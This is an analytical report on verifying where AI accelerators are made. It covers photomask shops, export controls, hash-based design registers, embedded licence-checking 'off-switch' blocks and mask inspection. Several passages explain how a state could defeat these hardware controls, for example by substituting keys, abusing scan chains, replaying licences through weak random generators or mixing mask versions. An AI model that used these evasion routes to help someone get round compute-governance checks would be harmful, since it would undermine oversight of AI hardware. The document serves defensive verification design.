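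It is unclear which mask shop supplies the Huawei-linked fabs. They might buy masks from SMIC, run their own shop, or use one that has attracted no attention. A verifier should therefore ask China to declare explicitly who makes Huawei's masks, instead of assuming that SMIC's shop does. Each new fab printing the same accelerator would need its own copy of the mask set, though more fabs would not necessarily mean many more designs.

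Chinese-owned merchant mask makers are well behind SMIC. Longtu Photomask ships masks for 90 nm processes in volume and has sent 65 nm samples to customers for testing. Longtu says Chinese mask makers have largely replaced imports at 130 nm and above, are quickly replacing them between 130 and 65 nm, and are still at the planning stage for 40 to 28 nm. Very few firms in China can mass-produce masks below 28 nm. Longtu was asking investors for up to 1.46 billion yuan to build a 40 to 28 nm line when it wrote this, so it had a reason to understate the competition.

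Longtu's schedule suggests how much warning a verifier would have. An electron-beam writer takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and more than two years in total to deliver, install and tune. Chip factories then need another 18 to 24 months or longer to qualify a mask supplier at 40 nm and below. If these steps happen in sequence, a line ordered in 2026 would reach volume sales around 2030. A government that wanted the masks urgently could skip much of the commercial qualification, but it would still have to wait for the writer unless it already had one.

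A mask plant with low sales can still have spare capacity. Longtu's new factory in Zhuhai ran its mask writers on customers' masks for 6,077 hours in 2025, only 33 per cent of the hours available. The remaining 12,000 or so hours would have been enough to write over a thousand plates at ten hours each. Longtu's writers are too coarse for an accelerator's critical layers, but the same calculation would apply to a more advanced shop. Chinese mask makers report these hours to the stock exchange, where a false figure can bring penalties, so inspectors could start from filings that were not prepared for them.

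Newway Photomask (路维光电), another Shenzhen company, mainly makes masks for displays. In its answers to the stock exchange, it says the semiconductor lines in a recent expansion cover 130 nm and above, and it names SMIC Ningbo among the customers (路维光电, 2026). Its competitor Qingyi is investing about 605 million yuan in the first phase of a plant for high-end semiconductor masks. The amount shows ambition, but it doesn't establish which process node the plant will reach.

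New Ray Mask of Guangzhou deserves closer attention because its chairman, Tzu-yin Chiu, used to run SMIC. DIGITIMES's *Former SMIC CEO targets China photomask IPO after 12-inch wafer bet* (2026) reports that the company has begun the formal guidance that precedes a share listing in China. Chiu's experience could help the company win advanced work, but it is not evidence of what the factory can make. If the listing goes ahead, the prospectus should show the company's processes, main suppliers and largest customers, and the exchange may question the company as closely as it questioned Longtu and Newway.

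The table separates what each company has shown from what it has announced or claimed.

| Company | Type | Finest process shown | Announced or claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Captive | 2 nm class, inferred from chips on the market | Finer processes in development |
| SMIC | Captive | 7 nm class, inferred from chips on the market | 5 nm-level production, according to Nikkei's sources |
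| Photronics | Merchant | 28 nm or somewhat finer | 7 nm and below, including EUV, in research |
| Tekscend | Merchant | Not established | Down to 1 nm, including EUV |
| DNP | Merchant | Not established | EUV masks for the 3 nm and 2 nm classes |
| New Ray Mask | Chinese merchant | Not established | Share listing in preparation |
| Longtu Photomask | Chinese merchant | 90 nm in volume, 65 nm in samples | 40 to 28 nm line |
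| Newway | Chinese merchant | 130 nm and above, mainly displays | More display lines |
| Qingyi | Chinese merchant | Not established | High-end semiconductor mask plant |

### Blanks, writers, inspection machines and pellicles

Mask shops everywhere depend on a small group of suppliers, most of them Japanese. Photronics buys its quartz blanks mainly from Japan and South Korea. It warns investors that blanks, pellicles and mask-making machines have few suppliers, and that late blanks could delay its deliveries. Supply is most concentrated for EUV blanks, nearly all of which come from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC.

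The most advanced mask writers come from IMS and the Japanese company NuFlare. Longtu names NuFlare and JEOL, also Japanese, as examples of the few firms that make electron-beam writers, and says buyers must pay 30 to 50 per cent in advance to reserve one. The manufacturer therefore knows about a new advanced mask shop at least a year before the shop produces anything. If manufacturers reported their orders to the verifier, it would learn about new shops before they opened, but not about writers already installed or resold.

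Mask shops often use laser writers for coarser layers and displays. Newway buys its laser writers from Mycronic in Sweden and Heidelberg Instruments in Germany. Inspection machines come mainly from KLA in California and Lasertec in Yokohama. Lasertec is the only commercial supplier of machines that inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light. Japanese firms, including Mitsui Chemicals and Shin-Etsu, lead in pellicles.

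China has some substitutes for these products, mostly at the coarser end. Newway says the large quartz plates and optical film for its display masks come mainly from Japan and South Korea, and some Chinese suppliers can provide small amounts. In a 2026 draft Hong Kong prospectus, a Chinese maker of direct-write lithography machines, which draw a pattern without a mask, describes itself as one of only three companies in China whose products can be used to make masks (business chapter, *業務*). The industry chapter (*行業概覽*) gives the line widths of such machines in mass production as 50 micrometres down to 100 nm.

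A machine limited to 100 nm lines could draw the finest lines for a single DUV exposure, which are about 160 nm wide at the mask's fourfold scale. It could not draw the thinner assist features beside them or the tiny OPC adjustments to their edges. It would also have to place each shape within a nanometre or two of its intended position. Machines of this type could plausibly write the upper wiring layers of an accelerator, but the critical layers still seem to need a foreign electron-beam writer. China could be developing its own without announcing it, and the writers already in the country will work for years.

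### What export controls cover

Masks and mask tools come under an international control list that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all apply. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states, agrees on the list, and each member then writes it into national law. In the American and European versions, entry 3B001 covers chipmaking equipment and includes the following:

- electron-beam, ion-beam and laser machines for making masks, above a set precision
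- masks designed for certain chips that are on the list themselves
- multilayer masks with a phase-shift layer, for scanners that use light with a wavelength below 245 nm
- blanks with a reflective coating for EUV

A phase-shift layer delays part of the light so that waves cancel at the edges of a shape, which sharpens the image. Many 193 nm masks for critical layers have one, so the entry covers more than EUV masks. But Longtu explains that some critical layers at 28 nm and below use a different mask, which has an opaque film of molybdenum and silicon and no phase shift. That type would be covered only if the chip it prints were on the list. The entry also leaves out ordinary DUV blanks, which SMIC's mask shop needs most.

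The listed items need a licence for export to China. Since October 2022 the United States has also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it will help make advanced logic chips in China. It also restricts what American citizens and companies may do to support such production. These rules can cover an unlisted blank or a plain mask, and they limit what Photronics could supply from Xiamen to a 7 nm-class line. Since December 2020, SMIC has also been on the US Entity List, which imposes licence requirements on exports to named companies.

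Japan and the Netherlands added their own export controls in 2023. Both countries' controls cover EUV pellicles and the equipment for making them, and Japan's also cover machines for inspecting EUV masks. These controls make it harder for China to build an EUV mask shop but do much less to restrict the DUV masks that its fabs use now. Newway told the Shanghai exchange in March 2026 that Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Germany had no special restrictions on the materials and laser writers it was buying, but it was buying them for display masks. Longtu plans to buy electron-beam writers for its 28 nm line, so it presumably expects to get licences. It also names export controls as one reason so few Chinese firms can make masks below 28 nm.

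The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment closer to the American ones. Its effect on the mask industry depends on which items the final text covers. Controls on equipment could cover mask writers and inspection tools, most of which come from outside the United States. Blanks and finished masks are not equipment, so the law would need to name them separately or cover them through a ban on supplying particular factories.

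Tighter controls would make verification harder, because each foreign supplier that leaves China takes its records with it. DIGITIMES reports that SMIC and Hua Hong have formed a joint platform for materials supply to reduce their reliance on the United States. An agreement could instead allow suppliers to sell DUV blanks and writer parts to declared shops if they report every shipment. The supplying governments would have to accept that these sales help China make chips, which the controls were meant to prevent.

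### Sites to declare and inspect, in order

A mask shop ranks higher if it can make masks for critical layers and if few outsiders see its work. Every shop on the list should declare its mask writers by serial number, whatever its rank.

1. **SMIC's mask shop, at every location.** It probably makes the critical masks for China's most advanced chips, and the customer is the same company. Inspectors would want a permanent presence here.
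2. **Any shop that supplies the Huawei-linked fabs.** China would have to identify these sites. If it names only SMIC, inspectors should check whether SMIC's writers have enough hours for all the fabs involved.
3. **TSMC's mask shops, then Samsung's and Intel's.** China would hardly accept inspections at SMIC without checks on American accelerators, most of which TSMC prints. Taiwan's status makes access politically difficult, so the two sides might have to use inspectors from a third country.
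4. **The Photronics and DNP plant in Xiamen, and Tekscend's site in Shanghai.** Their equipment may be good enough for some critical layers, and their parent companies could supply a second copy of the records.
5. **New Ray Mask, Qingyi and Longtu.** One visit to list their machines, followed by audits of the records, would probably do for now. The delivery of a writer suitable for 28 nm or below should move a shop up to the fourth group.
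6. **Advanced merchant plants outside China, including those of Photronics in Boise and Taiwan.** A host could order masks from them, so they should report orders for advanced logic. Their own governments could do most of the inspecting.
7. **Newway and other shops that mainly make display masks.** A yearly declaration of machines and semiconductor customers should be enough unless a shop buys an electron-beam writer.

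## Registering a chip design by its mask data

A register of approved designs would give inspectors something to compare a mask shop's plates with. The host would submit the complete layout of each advanced chip it wanted to make. Reviewers would check that the layout includes the governance feature and that no other circuit bypasses it. The verifier would then store a short fingerprint of the data for every mask, and the agreement would allow the host to write masks only from files whose fingerprints are on the register.

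### What the host submits

A fab inserts missing blocks, adds dummy metal and distorts the patterns before it writes a mask, so reviewers need more than the designers' original file. For every layer, they need the layout after the fab's edits, the final mask data, and the recipe that converts that layout into the mask data.

Reviewers also need the circuit description behind the layout. Engineers write a chip's logic as text in a hardware description language. Software converts the text into a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them, and then into shapes. Reviewers can reverse the last step with extraction software, which identifies the transistors and the wires joining them from the shapes. If the extracted netlist matches the one made from the text, the layout holds the circuit that the engineers described. Chip companies already run this comparison, called layout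 versus schematic, before tape-out. Reviewers could then mostly read the text, where a counter takes a few lines, but they would have to supply their own software to check the billions of shapes.

The reviewers must also check that the mask data corresponds to the layout, by rerunning the fab's optical proximity correction (OPC) or simulating what the masks would print. Otherwise, the host could show them one layout and register mask data for a different one.

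Each register entry would list the masks by number, with the file format, the version of the OPC recipe, and the fingerprints of the layout and the mask data. The host would keep the files themselves, perhaps in a safe that neither side can open alone, because the reviewers will need them again when the design changes.

### Hashes and commitments

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a value usually 256 bits long that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for eighty masks take up 2,560 bytes. Hashing a one-terabyte mask file at a gigabyte per second takes about seventeen minutes, which is quick by the standards of mask making.

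By brute force, finding a file that matches a given n-bit hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts, but finding any two files that share a hash takes only about 2ⁿᐟ². The smaller number applies here because the host prepares the files. The host could look for an honest file and a dishonest one with the same hash, submit the honest one and write masks from the other. With a 256-bit hash, that would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. However, researchers sometimes find shortcuts, and they have already produced two PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function.

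Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, suggest that when states in a treaty distrust each other, each should propose a hash function it trusts. A function that combines the two stays secure if either one does.

A commitment lets a party fix a statement now and reveal it later. The party picks a random number r, computes H(r ‖ M), where H is the hash function, M is the message and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and hands over the result. It can later reveal r and M, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that M has not changed. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses at M. Without it, a rival with a stolen layout could hash the file and learn whether it was on the register.

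According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed using commitments in arms control in 1990, for declaring NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe. Philippe and colleagues apply commitments to North Korea, which might not want to hand over a complete list of its nuclear sites at the start of talks. They cover the country with a grid of 151,200 points and commit to what is at each one, including the empty ones. They arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which every hash above the bottom row is the hash of the two below it. North Korea would publish only the top hash, or root, and could later disclose one site without revealing anything about the others.

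The same structure works for a mask set. Each mask gets a place in the bottom row, and the root represents the whole set. Eighty masks fit in a tree with 128 places, so the host can prove that a mask belongs to the set by supplying the mask's data, its random number and seven other hashes.

A host could also commit to designs that it isn't ready to show, such as military chips. If such a chip turned up later, the host would have to open the matching entry or admit that it had never declared the design. But a commitment does not replace a review. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes the usual way to limit inspection work, in which a party commits to a large body of data and the verifier picks a small fraction to inspect. This works for warehouses full of separate items but badly for a circuit. If three masks out of eighty were altered and the verifier opened twenty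 at random, the chance of opening at least one altered mask would be about 58 per cent, and even then a single mask seldom shows what a circuit does.

### Ten thousand off-switches

Reviewers could check a design for a specific feature. For example, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an accelerator. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and performs it only if the block has recently received a licence.

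A licence works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it out through the chip's owner to whoever authorises use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key that never leaves its own premises.
3. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which is built into its circuit, and adds a set amount to a usage allowance.
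4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops its part of the chip, and the allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like Nvidia's H100.

The public key is the easiest thing to check from mask data. Petrie puts it in mask ROM, memory whose bits are fixed by the chip's printed pattern, for example by whether a connection is present. A reviewer can read the key directly from the layout and compare it with the authoriser's. The check matters because a host could leave all ten thousand blocks intact but print its own public key in them. The blocks would then work perfectly and accept licences the host signed for itself.

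Checking for a bypass takes more effort. Petrie recommends auditing the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computation and data. Software can delete the gated operations from the extracted netlist and show what is left, but a person must then judge whether the remainder could do useful AI work. Reviewers would also check the scan chains, test circuits in most chips that let factory testers load any value into the registers. If a scan chain could write to the usage allowance, the host could increase the allowance without a licence.

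The random number generator is harder to judge, because the layout shows its circuit but the randomness of its output also depends on electrical behaviour. Petrie estimates that, with a proper 128-bit nonce, the chance of matching an earlier licence is about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences. A generator that secretly produced only a million different values would start repeating almost at once across a large fleet, and the host could replay old licences. Petrie accepts that the integrity of these generators is hard to verify and suggests including some blocks that do without them. Some of his variants rely on secrets written into each chip after manufacture, and masks can show the storage for those secrets but not the contents.

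Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop people from unlocking finished chips. Someone with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits on a chip, would have to make thousands of precise edits to every chip. A host that controls the mask data could make all the edits once, with a script, and they would appear on every chip. Having many blocks gives little protection against that attack, but it makes the attack easier to detect, because disabling ten thousand separate blocks means changing the pattern in about ten thousand places. An inspector who examined a random one per cent of the blocks would expect to find about a hundred alterations.

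Petrie proposes countering supply-chain tampering by auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. The register would cover the audit and provide a trusted reference for checking the sampled chips.

### Reviewing a design the host wants to keep secret

A reviewer who saw only the security blocks could confirm that they exist, but confirming that they control the chip requires access to the whole layout, which is among a chip company's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts intense resistance from firms such as TSMC and Nvidia, and from their governments, unless there is a way to verify production without revealing trade secrets. Chinese firms would presumably object just as strongly.

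The simplest arrangement is a reading room on the host's territory. A few reviewers would work on computers that never leave the room and take away only the hashes and a verdict, though they would still remember what they had read. Scher and Thiergart have something similar in mind with their small groups of experts.

Cryptographers have tried to remove the need for anyone to read the design. *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a buyer can check a property of a circuit without seeing the circuit or revealing the property to the seller. Each side turns its part into a logical formula, and their computers jointly search for a case in which the circuit violates the property. One test, similar to a reviewer's question about bypasses, was whether any wrong input could get past the password check on a debugging port.

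The system verified twelve of thirteen test designs, but the largest one listed has 7,626 lines of code, far fewer than an accelerator would. One 111-line design took more than fourteen hours, or about 44 minutes once the seller had removed the parts irrelevant to the property. Removing them required the buyer to reveal which signals the property involved. More seriously, the method assumes that both sides follow the protocol honestly and enter their real data, and a host that wanted to cheat would enter a different design. The method also checks the circuit description, so someone would still have to show that the masks match it.

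Another option is confidential computing, in which a secure processor would run checking software that both sides approved and release only the verdict and the hashes. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that a state with strong cyber skills might find flaws in existing versions of this technology. The two sides would also have to agree on who makes the processor.

It may be easier to reduce how much of the design needs careful reading. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival states could design the security components together and justify each choice. They worry about weaknesses that a reviewer cannot spot afterwards, and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers. Comparing netlists would not reveal such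 a weakness, because the chip would match its description exactly. If both sides had agreed on one security block for each manufacturing process, software could compare ten thousand copies of it with the original. Reviewers could then concentrate on the connections between the blocks and the rest of the chip.

Language models might speed up reading the design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys their use in security checks and reports a trial on an open-source Nvidia accelerator design, focusing on one module. Checking a full commercial accelerator would be a far larger task, and if the host had access to the same model, it might know what the model tends to miss.

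### Replacing three masks out of eighty

Designers soon revise most chips to fix faults or improve yield. They do this by replacing some of the masks, often only those for the wiring, because changing the transistor layers would mean starting over with new wafers. In August 2024, Nvidia told investors that it had changed a mask for its Blackwell accelerator to improve yield.

Suppose the host has registered a design with eighty masks and then finds a fault in one wiring layer. Masks 31 and 32 together print that layer, and mask 33 prints the vertical connections to the layer above. The host replaces all three masks.

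| Part of the set | Hash in the register | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| Masks 1 to 30 | Unchanged | Confirm that the hashes match |
| Masks 31 and 32 | New | Examine every changed shape and the wires it belongs to |
| Mask 33 | New | Examine every added or missing connection |
| Masks 34 to 80 | Unchanged | Confirm that the hashes match |
| The set as a whole | New root | Extract the circuit again and repeat the bypass checks |

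The three new hashes at the bottom of the tree change eleven hashes above them, as well as the root. The hashes don't show how much changed on each mask, since moving one wire alters a hash as thoroughly as redrawing the layer. The reviewers have to overlay the old and new files to see the differences.

They also have to recheck the complete circuit, even though 77 masks are unchanged, because a wire on one layer can connect or disconnect transistors anywhere beneath it. Changing three masks would be enough to tie the output of every security block to "allowed". Much of this work is automatic, so a small, honest revision might need only a few days of human attention.

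A layer's hash stays the same only if its file is identical bit for bit. GDSII files include the date they were last modified, so saving a layout again can change its hash even if no shapes have changed. The verifier can avoid this by hashing the files in an agreed standard form, with dates removed and shapes in a fixed order. An update to the fab's OPC model is harder to handle, because it changes the mask data for many layers and reviewers must check each of them against the old layout.

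A host could also mix versions. After the revision, masks 31 to 33 each exist in an old and a new version, which makes eight possible combinations, and the reviewers have approved only two. If the host revised the same three masks four times, there would be 125 combinations and only five approved sets. Most of the others would produce broken chips, but a host might plan two harmless-looking revisions so that one mask from the first and two from the second disabled the licence check. Each of those masks would match its entry in the register. The verifier must therefore approve whole sets, each with its own root, and inspectors must ask which set a fab used on a given wafer.

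Petrie recommends a different authorisation key for each batch of chips, so that a thief who stole one private key could unlock only one batch. If the key is stored in mask ROM, this would add to the number of revisions, because every new key needs at least one new mask. The verifier could handle these revisions quickly by approving the design with a marked area for the key. Software would then confirm that nothing outside that area had changed and that the new bits encoded a key the authoriser had issued.

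People would have to review the other revisions. If a country had ten registered designs and revised each four times a year, the forty revisions, at two weeks each, would keep two teams busy almost all year. The delay would burden the host more than the verifier, because advanced masks take only about eleven days from order to delivery. Companies would press for exemptions, and a host that wanted to cheat could overwhelm the reviewers with trivial revisions.

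One remedy is to let the fab print the revised chip during the review and keep the chips in a sealed store until the reviewers finish. A new wafer spends about three months in the fab, so an ordinary review would not delay the host. Reviewers have less time when the fab has kept wafers with finished transistors in reserve and only needs to add the new wiring.

### Signed logs of the fab's edits

The register records the mask data as it stands at the moment of review. *Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, proposed a scheme around 2010 that would have recorded how the data reached that state. It was meant for a company that sends its design to an outside fab and fears that an employee there will tamper with it.

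They put a trusted platform module (TPM) in each computer that edits the layout, converts it or controls the mask writer. A TPM is a small security chip that holds a secret signing key and a few special registers. Software cannot simply write a chosen value into such a register. It can only add to it, by the rule

R_new = H(R_old ‖ data)

so the final value depends on everything that went in and on the order in which it went in.

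The computer first hashes its editing software into the register, so that the customer could detect a substitute program, and then adds the hash of the customer's layout. The software logs each edit an engineer makes, along with the engineer's login, the workstation and the time. When the engineer commits the edits, the TPM adds the log to the register and signs the result. The fab sends the log and signature to the customer, who repeats the calculation from the original layout and can see exactly what the fab changed.

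During conversion, the software computes a digest, a short summary of the geometry of the masks, and signs that too. The computer at the mask writer checks the signature and adds a serial number that identifies the production run. It then includes a record of all this in the mask pattern itself, so that every chip carries it. Bloom and colleagues give two ways to print the record:

- **As a picture.** Shapes in an unused part of the mask spell out the data, and someone reads them later by imaging the chip.
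- **As a readable register.** The designers include a row of bits that are all set to 1, but leave a gap in the wire from each bit. The mask closes the gap wherever the record needs a 1, and a tester reads the result through one of the chip's pins.

The picture needs less design work and space than the register, but the register can be read without imaging. Either way, the fab can print only the final hash, which would reveal tampering, or the full history, which would also help to trace the culprit. Each entry in the history has a 16-bit login, an 8-bit location, a 32-bit time and a 256-bit hash, for a total of 312 bits. By the paper's estimate, three such entries need 936 transistors per mask, not counting the circuitry that reads them. Eighty masks would need about 75,000 transistors, roughly a millionth of the number in an H100.

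The scheme depends on the fab's owner being honest, which Bloom and colleagues assume because owners have legal and financial reasons to provide a trustworthy service. They assume that only individual employees might cheat, and that these attackers cannot open the computers or alter a finished mask. They also acknowledge that a resourceful attacker might etch over the printed digest, and that TPMs can't withstand physical tampering.

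A state that owns the fab can get around all of these limits. It could open the computers and extract the signing keys, or prepare the altered masks on a computer with no TPM. The printed digest would not reveal the alteration, because nothing forces a mask's digest to match the rest of its pattern. The state could copy the digest from an approved mask onto an altered one, and every chip would then carry the approved design's digest without containing that design.

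Part of the scheme still works if the verifier supplies the equipment. Inspectors could install their own sealed computers for the final edits and conversion, and receive the signed logs as the work happens instead of asking for them years later. To evade this, the host would need a second, hidden line for preparing data and time on an unmonitored mask writer. Aarne and Petrie suggest a stricter control for the factory that makes their proposed security processor. Its manufacturing machines would be locked to the approved design, and any other design would need authorisation from an international representative. A mask writer could similarly reject any file whose hash is not on the register. IMS or NuFlare would have to build in the lock, and the host's engineers would have years of unsupervised access to the machine in which to defeat it.

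Chip companies have commercial reasons to want similar records. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a talk in which Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD proposed using hashes and digital signatures to link design files, manufacturing records and finished chips, with outside auditors checking the results. The article gives no technical details, but a system built for customers could give treaty inspectors a starting point. It would have the same weakness as *Fab Forensics* when the manufacturer is the suspect.

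### Registers that already exist

Governments have kept registers of chip layouts for decades. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gave American chip designers a special right against copying, which they register with the U.S. Copyright Office. The law calls the protected pattern a "mask work", meaning the pattern in the chip's layers, not the photomasks. For a chip already on sale, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires four copies of the chip and pictures of its layers. Owners who claim trade secrets may withhold up to two in every five layers. Applied to eighty masks, that rule would let a host hide 32 of them, far more than it needs to conceal a bypass.

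The office does not test what the circuit does or ask a fab for its mask data. Registration takes effect on the date the office has received an acceptable form, the fee and the deposit. Protection lasts ten years if the owner registers within two years of the first sale. In those two years, a fab could print hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The system works because competitors watch for copying and take suspected cases to court, where the deposit helps to show what the owner claimed.

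China has had a similar register since 2001, run by its national intellectual property office. Applicants file copies or drawings of the layout, with sample chips if the product is already on sale. If the design has not yet been sold, they may keep up to half of the layout's area confidential. The office does a preliminary examination of the application but does not analyze the circuit. Both countries already accept that companies can deposit layouts with a government body, which may help negotiators. But neither register is a model for the review, and in both cases the company deposits its secrets with an office it chooses rather than a foreign rival.

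Optical discs are a closer parallel to masks, because a factory presses huge numbers of identical discs from one master. In 1994 IFPI, the record industry's international federation, and Philips introduced source identification codes to fight piracy. The machine that writes a master engraves its own code, and the mould that presses the discs adds another. Anyone with a magnifying glass can read both and work out which plant made a disc. Because the codes identify only the machines, a plant could press an illegal album with genuine codes. Pirates also scratched the codes off their moulds. Investigators responded by collecting sample discs from known plants and matching the tiny marks each mould leaves.

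China agreed to require the codes under a 1995 agreement with the United States, which also obliged plants to verify foreign titles with the rights holders' organisations before pressing them. This was a register of approved content, enforced at the factories that made the copies. Piracy continued, and in 1996 China closed more than a dozen plants after Washington threatened trade sanctions. The Chinese government could shut down private factories that broke the rules, but if a state-backed fab making accelerators for a national AI programme did so, the government would have to act against its own project.

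## Inspecting finished masks against the registered design

Inspectors could check plates against the register with machines that mask shops already own. The shops use these machines to find dust and writing errors by comparing each plate with a data file. The same comparison could expose a deliberate change, as long as it uses the registered file and the host cannot influence the result.

### How a machine compares a plate with a file

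The mask lies on a moving stage while the machine lights a small patch of it and a camera records a magnified image. *Source performance metrics for EUV mask inspection* (2020), by Juschkin, Wack and Westphal of the toolmaker KLA, describes a mask that keeps moving while the camera records it. The camera shifts its stored charge from row to row in step with the moving image, so each point on the mask has longer to build up a signal.

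Meanwhile, a computer simulates how a perfect mask would look in the same machine. It converts the shapes in the file to pixels, rounds the corners as writing and etching would, and adds the blur of the machine's optics. It then aligns the two images and flags each place where they differ by more than a threshold. Engineers call this die-to-database inspection, where a die is one copy of a chip.

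KLA estimates that a machine has to record 20 to 30 trillion pixels per mask. If those pixels cover the full pattern area, each is a square 21 to 26 nm wide on the mask, or roughly 5 to 6.5 nm on the wafer. At one byte per pixel, the image of one mask takes up 20 to 30 terabytes.

Chipmakers want to find any flaw that changes the width of a printed shape by 10 per cent or more. Juschkin and colleagues estimate the effect of a small flaw as

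change in width ≈ (a/h)²

where a is the width of the flaw and h is half the distance from one line to the next, both measured on the mask. If the wafer's lines are 16 nm wide, h is 64 nm, and a 20 nm flaw is enough to cause a 10 per cent change. Existing machines can find flaws that small. Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues, in *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography*, a 2019 paper from Lasertec, show images of flaws under 20 nm wide on 80 nm contact holes.

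The camera has to collect enough light for the flaw to stand out from random noise. The number of photons it needs from a patch as wide as one line is about

n = ((1 + ε) × T / C)²

where C is the contrast between a flawed patch and a sound one, T is how far the signal must rise above the noise, and ε allows for noise in the machine itself. With KLA's values of T = 7 and ε = 0.1, a flaw with a contrast of 10 per cent needs about 6,000 photons. A missing line or contact has a contrast near 100 per cent and needs only about sixty.

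A host that wants to disable a licence check needs the change to work on every chip, so it would normally add or remove whole shapes. Inspection machines are therefore far more sensitive than a verifier needs. A verifier could in principle scan with much less light, although the machine would still have to move the plate and read out the pixels.

### Why a neighbouring chip is a poor reference

Lasertec (2026) defines two other kinds of comparison in its announcement of a new machine. Die-to-die inspection compares neighbouring copies of a chip on the same mask, and single-die inspection checks one chip for defects without an outside reference. Both work well for finding dust, because a speck rarely lands in the same spot on two chips.

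Neither die-to-die nor single-die inspection can show that a mask matches its registered design. If the host altered the file, the mask writer drew the alteration on every copy of the chip, so comparing one copy with another shows no difference. Single-die inspection relies on the mask's own pattern to establish what is normal, so it would also pass ten thousand security blocks altered in the same way.

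An accelerator's mask usually has no second copy of the chip to compare, because one chip fills the exposure field. EE Journal (2014) reported that masks with a single chip were already more common than masks with several at the leading edge. It added that comparing repeated cells within a chip had become less useful, because optical proximity correction (OPC) can give identical cells different shapes on the mask. According to Semiconductor Digest, stray light varies across the field of an EUV scanner, so mask makers may deliberately draw neighbouring copies of a chip differently to make them print alike.

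The file is also the better reference for finding small flaws. Lasertec engineers explain in a paper in the newsletter issue *Yesterday's impossible creates tomorrow's possibilities* (Rankin, 2023) that every real pattern has slightly rough edges. In a die-to-die comparison, the roughness of both chips adds noise, while a reference computed from the file has smooth edges.

A verifier has to find out which machines can compare a mask with its registered design. KLA's *Reticle Manufacturing* page lists this die-to-database mode for the machines it sells to mask shops. For its main fab machines, which check masks on arrival and again after cleaning, KLA's newer product list names only single-die and multi-die methods. An inspector at a fab might therefore have to send a mask back to the mask shop for the comparison. Lasertec's 2026 machine suits both mask shops and fabs and offers all three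 modes, but only for chips of the 90 nm class and older.

### Light, electrons and hours per mask

DUV masks are easier to inspect than EUV masks, which helps a verifier in China. Leading inspection machines use 193 nm light, the same wavelength as the scanner. In the Semiconductor Digest article from the early 2010s, two KLA managers explained that some of these machines collect a wider cone of light from the mask than the scanner does, and so capture every flaw that matters. Thomas Scheruebl of the optics company Zeiss told Semiconductor Engineering that 193 nm inspection machines also work through the pellicle. An inspector could therefore examine a finished SMIC plate without removing its pellicle.

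EUV masks are harder to inspect. Miyai and colleagues compare inspecting one with 193 nm light to inspecting a DUV mask with 2,760 nm infrared light. EUV pellicles block 193 nm light, so the fab would have to remove the pellicle before inspection. Light at 193 nm also does not reveal some shallow pits and bumps in the mirror coating under the pattern, and these defects can ruin a printed shape. A host might try to make such a bump on purpose to break a connection, though placing thousands of them accurately would be hard.

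Machines that use 13.5 nm light, the wavelength of the EUV scanner, avoid these problems. Lasertec introduced the first in 2019 and has since announced one for fabs that scans three times as fast (Lasertec, 2025). In *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) report that the shorter wavelength improved resolution 4.7 times on their test patterns. They also report that DUV machines had done most EUV mask inspection until then.

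The older 193 nm light is still in use because it costs less. Huang, Wang and Lai (2023), in *A new 193nm inspection tool for N3 EUV mask inspection*, found that an improved 193 nm machine caught all the flaws TSMC cared about on 3 nm-class masks. They did this by comparing neighbouring chips, which is not possible on a mask for a single large accelerator. SPIE's *Photomask Technology 2025* (2025), the proceedings of the industry's main conference, includes papers on new machines at both wavelengths.

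Electron-beam inspection resolves the finest detail, but it is slow. KLA's managers forecast 40 to 80 hours per mask for the 22 nm generation and several hundred hours for later ones, with about one defect in ten missed. They doubted that multi-beam machines would be ready soon, but KLA has since built one and shipped several to leading mask shops. Electrons cannot usefully image a mask through its pellicle, so the shop has to do this inspection before fitting the pellicle.

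| Method | Best use | Time per mask | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 266 nm | Masks for 90 nm-class chips and older | As little as 22 minutes | Too coarse for an accelerator's critical layers |
| Light at 193 nm | Critical DUV masks | About 3 hours on an early 2010s machine | Blocked by EUV pellicles |
| Light at 13.5 nm | EUV masks, with or without a pellicle | 5 hours assumed in KLA's 2020 calculations | Expensive |
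| Electron beam | The finest patterns | 40 hours or more in the old forecast, less with many beams | Needs a bare plate |

Toolmakers seldom publish scan times for their newest machines, so five hours is a reasonable planning figure for a critical mask. If thirty of an accelerator's eighty masks were coarse enough for a 22-minute scan, scanning the full set would take about 260 hours, or eleven days with one machine of each kind working in turn. Scanning a revision that replaced three critical masks would take fifteen hours.

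Mask shops already scan each plate several times, and a verifier could compare the images from the last scan with the registered data. This would take little of the shop's time, which matters because mask shops run around the clock and would resent losing production time.

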